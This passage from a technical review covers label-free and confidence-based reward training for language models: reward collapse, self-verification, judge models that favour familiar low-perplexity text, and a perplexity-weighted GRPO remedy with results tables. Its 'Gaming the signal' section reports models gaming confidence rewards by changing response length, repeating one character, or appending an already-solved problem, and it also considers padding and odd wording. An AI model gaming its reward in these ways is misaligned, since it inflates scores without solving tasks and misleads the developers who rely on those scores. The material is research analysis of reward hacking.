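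The Model Collapse Step, which measures how long a model can train on an internal reward before it collapses, predicted how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning. A developer could use it to choose a base model without running the full training on every candidate.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (*Two is better than one*) attribute collapse to using a single internal reward and propose combining several. This should make it harder for a model to exploit a weakness in any one measure. But if all the rewards favour answers the model is already confident in, the combination will still reinforce its confident errors.

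An external check can correct such errors, and it doesn't always require a human to supply the answer. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but multiplying 83 by 97 quickly confirms them. He et al. tested self-verification, which makes use of the fact that some answers are easier to check than to produce. In their preliminary experiments, performance kept improving without the collapse they had seen with internal rewards.

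### Model judges that prefer familiar text

When no program can check an answer, developers often use another language model as the judge. The judge can make the same error as a confidence reward if it rates text as correct because it assigns that text a high probability.

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, found this tendency in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model solve problems from MATH and kept the problems on which all three reached the same final answer. This gave 630 solutions from each model, half of them correct. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions. Since the three sets of solutions had the same final answers, any difference in how a judge treated them had to come from their reasoning or wording.

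Qwen2-7B accepted 72% of its own wrong solutions but only 33% of Mistral's. It rejected 6% of its own correct solutions and 31% of Mistral's. Llama 3.1 8B was also much stricter with Mistral's solutions than with its own, but about equally strict with Qwen's. Mistral accepted around 90% of the wrong solutions from every model, so it was lenient in general.

To see whether familiarity explained the pattern, they computed each solution's perplexity under the judge and used it to sort the solutions into ten bins. They measured a judge's imbalance as the share of wrong solutions it accepts minus the share of correct ones it rejects. For all three judges, the imbalance fell as perplexity rose, so the judges were more inclined to accept wrong solutions with low perplexity and to reject correct ones with high perplexity. Some of the low-perplexity errors may have been harder to spot, but that would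 not explain why the judges rejected more of the unfamiliar correct solutions.

Their remedy trains the judge with GRPO to write critiques. The known correctness of the solution still determines the reward, and the perplexity of the solution (not of the critique) sets a weight on the advantage:

$$w=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ppl}/\overline{\mathrm{ppl}} & \text{if the critique accepts the solution}\\ \overline{\mathrm{ppl}}/\mathrm{ppl} & \text{if it rejects the solution}\end{cases}$$

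The average $\overline{\mathrm{ppl}}$ covers the solutions in the batch with the same true label and the same verdict. Suppose it is 1.5. A critique of a wrong solution with a perplexity of 1.2 gets a weight of 1.25 if it rejects the solution and 0.8 if it accepts it. For a correct solution with a perplexity of 2.0, the weights are 0.75 for rejecting and 1.33 for accepting. The judge therefore learns most from verdicts that go against its preference for low-perplexity solutions.

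As a side effect, the penalty for accepting a wrong solution because it looks familiar shrinks to 0.8 of its usual size, even though the method should correct this mistake. An outcome-conditioned weight would have increased the penalty.

A second change averages the loss separately over correct and wrong solutions, so that each class counts equally. The table gives accuracy and the average size of the imbalance, in percentage points, over the three sets of solutions:

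| Judge | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, perplexity-aware | Imbalance, untrained | Imbalance, GRPO | Imbalance, perplexity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 75.6 | 77.9 | 21.7 | 36.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 84.7 | 32.7 | 24.7 |

Plain GRPO made the judges more accurate but too strict. Qwen2-7B went from accepting most of its own wrong solutions to rejecting 35% of its correct ones. The perplexity-aware version made all three judges more balanced, though Mistral's gain in accuracy was negligible. In an ablation, Qwen2-7B reached 78.5% with the perplexity weights but without the class averaging, so the weights account for most of the improvement over GRPO. Tian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the test benchmarks, which probably inflates all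 the trained results somewhat.

### Gaming the signal

A model can raise a confidence reward without solving anything by writing text that is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues observed several versions of this, depending on the reward:

| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Write ever shorter responses |
| Mean token log-probability | Write ever longer responses |
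| Low token entropy | Produce the same character for every prompt |
| Self-certainty, scored by a frozen copy of the model | Append a problem that it had already solved |

Using the summed log-probability as the reward encourages a model to stop early, because each additional token can only lower the sum. Using the mean encourages longer outputs, since adding easily predicted tokens raises it. Accuracy fell with both rewards.

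The frozen copy gave useful rewards for about 100 updates. Then the model learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its response, and its responses grew sharply longer while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy computed self-certainty, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents such exploitation. Their experiments with larger models give reason to doubt this, because a 7-billion-parameter model already tended to go on to an unrelated problem after solving the given one, and training with the current policy as scorer made this worse. Training became stable only after they changed the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses.

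A verifier would have caught the repeated character but might have missed the padding. If a method gives more weight to confident successes, a correct solution followed by predictable filler gets a larger advantage than the same solution without it.

Methods that favour uncertain successes create the opposite incentive. A model could solve a problem in the usual way but use needlessly odd wording, and get a larger update because the NLL is higher. The label-free experiments can't show whether this happens, because they reward low NLL. The closest evidence is that CAPO is unstable without its filter for improbable successes, but Wang and colleagues did not attribute the instability to odd wording.

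Odd wording may be the milder problem. Reinforcing predictable text makes it more probable, which raises its reward further. Reinforcing an odd phrase lowers its NLL, which reduces the incentive to use it again. If a phrase goes from a probability of 0.05 to 0.5, its NLL drops from 3.0 to 0.7. The model would have to keep finding new odd phrases for a response to score above the others in its group. In CDE, the cap on the bonus weakens the incentive further.
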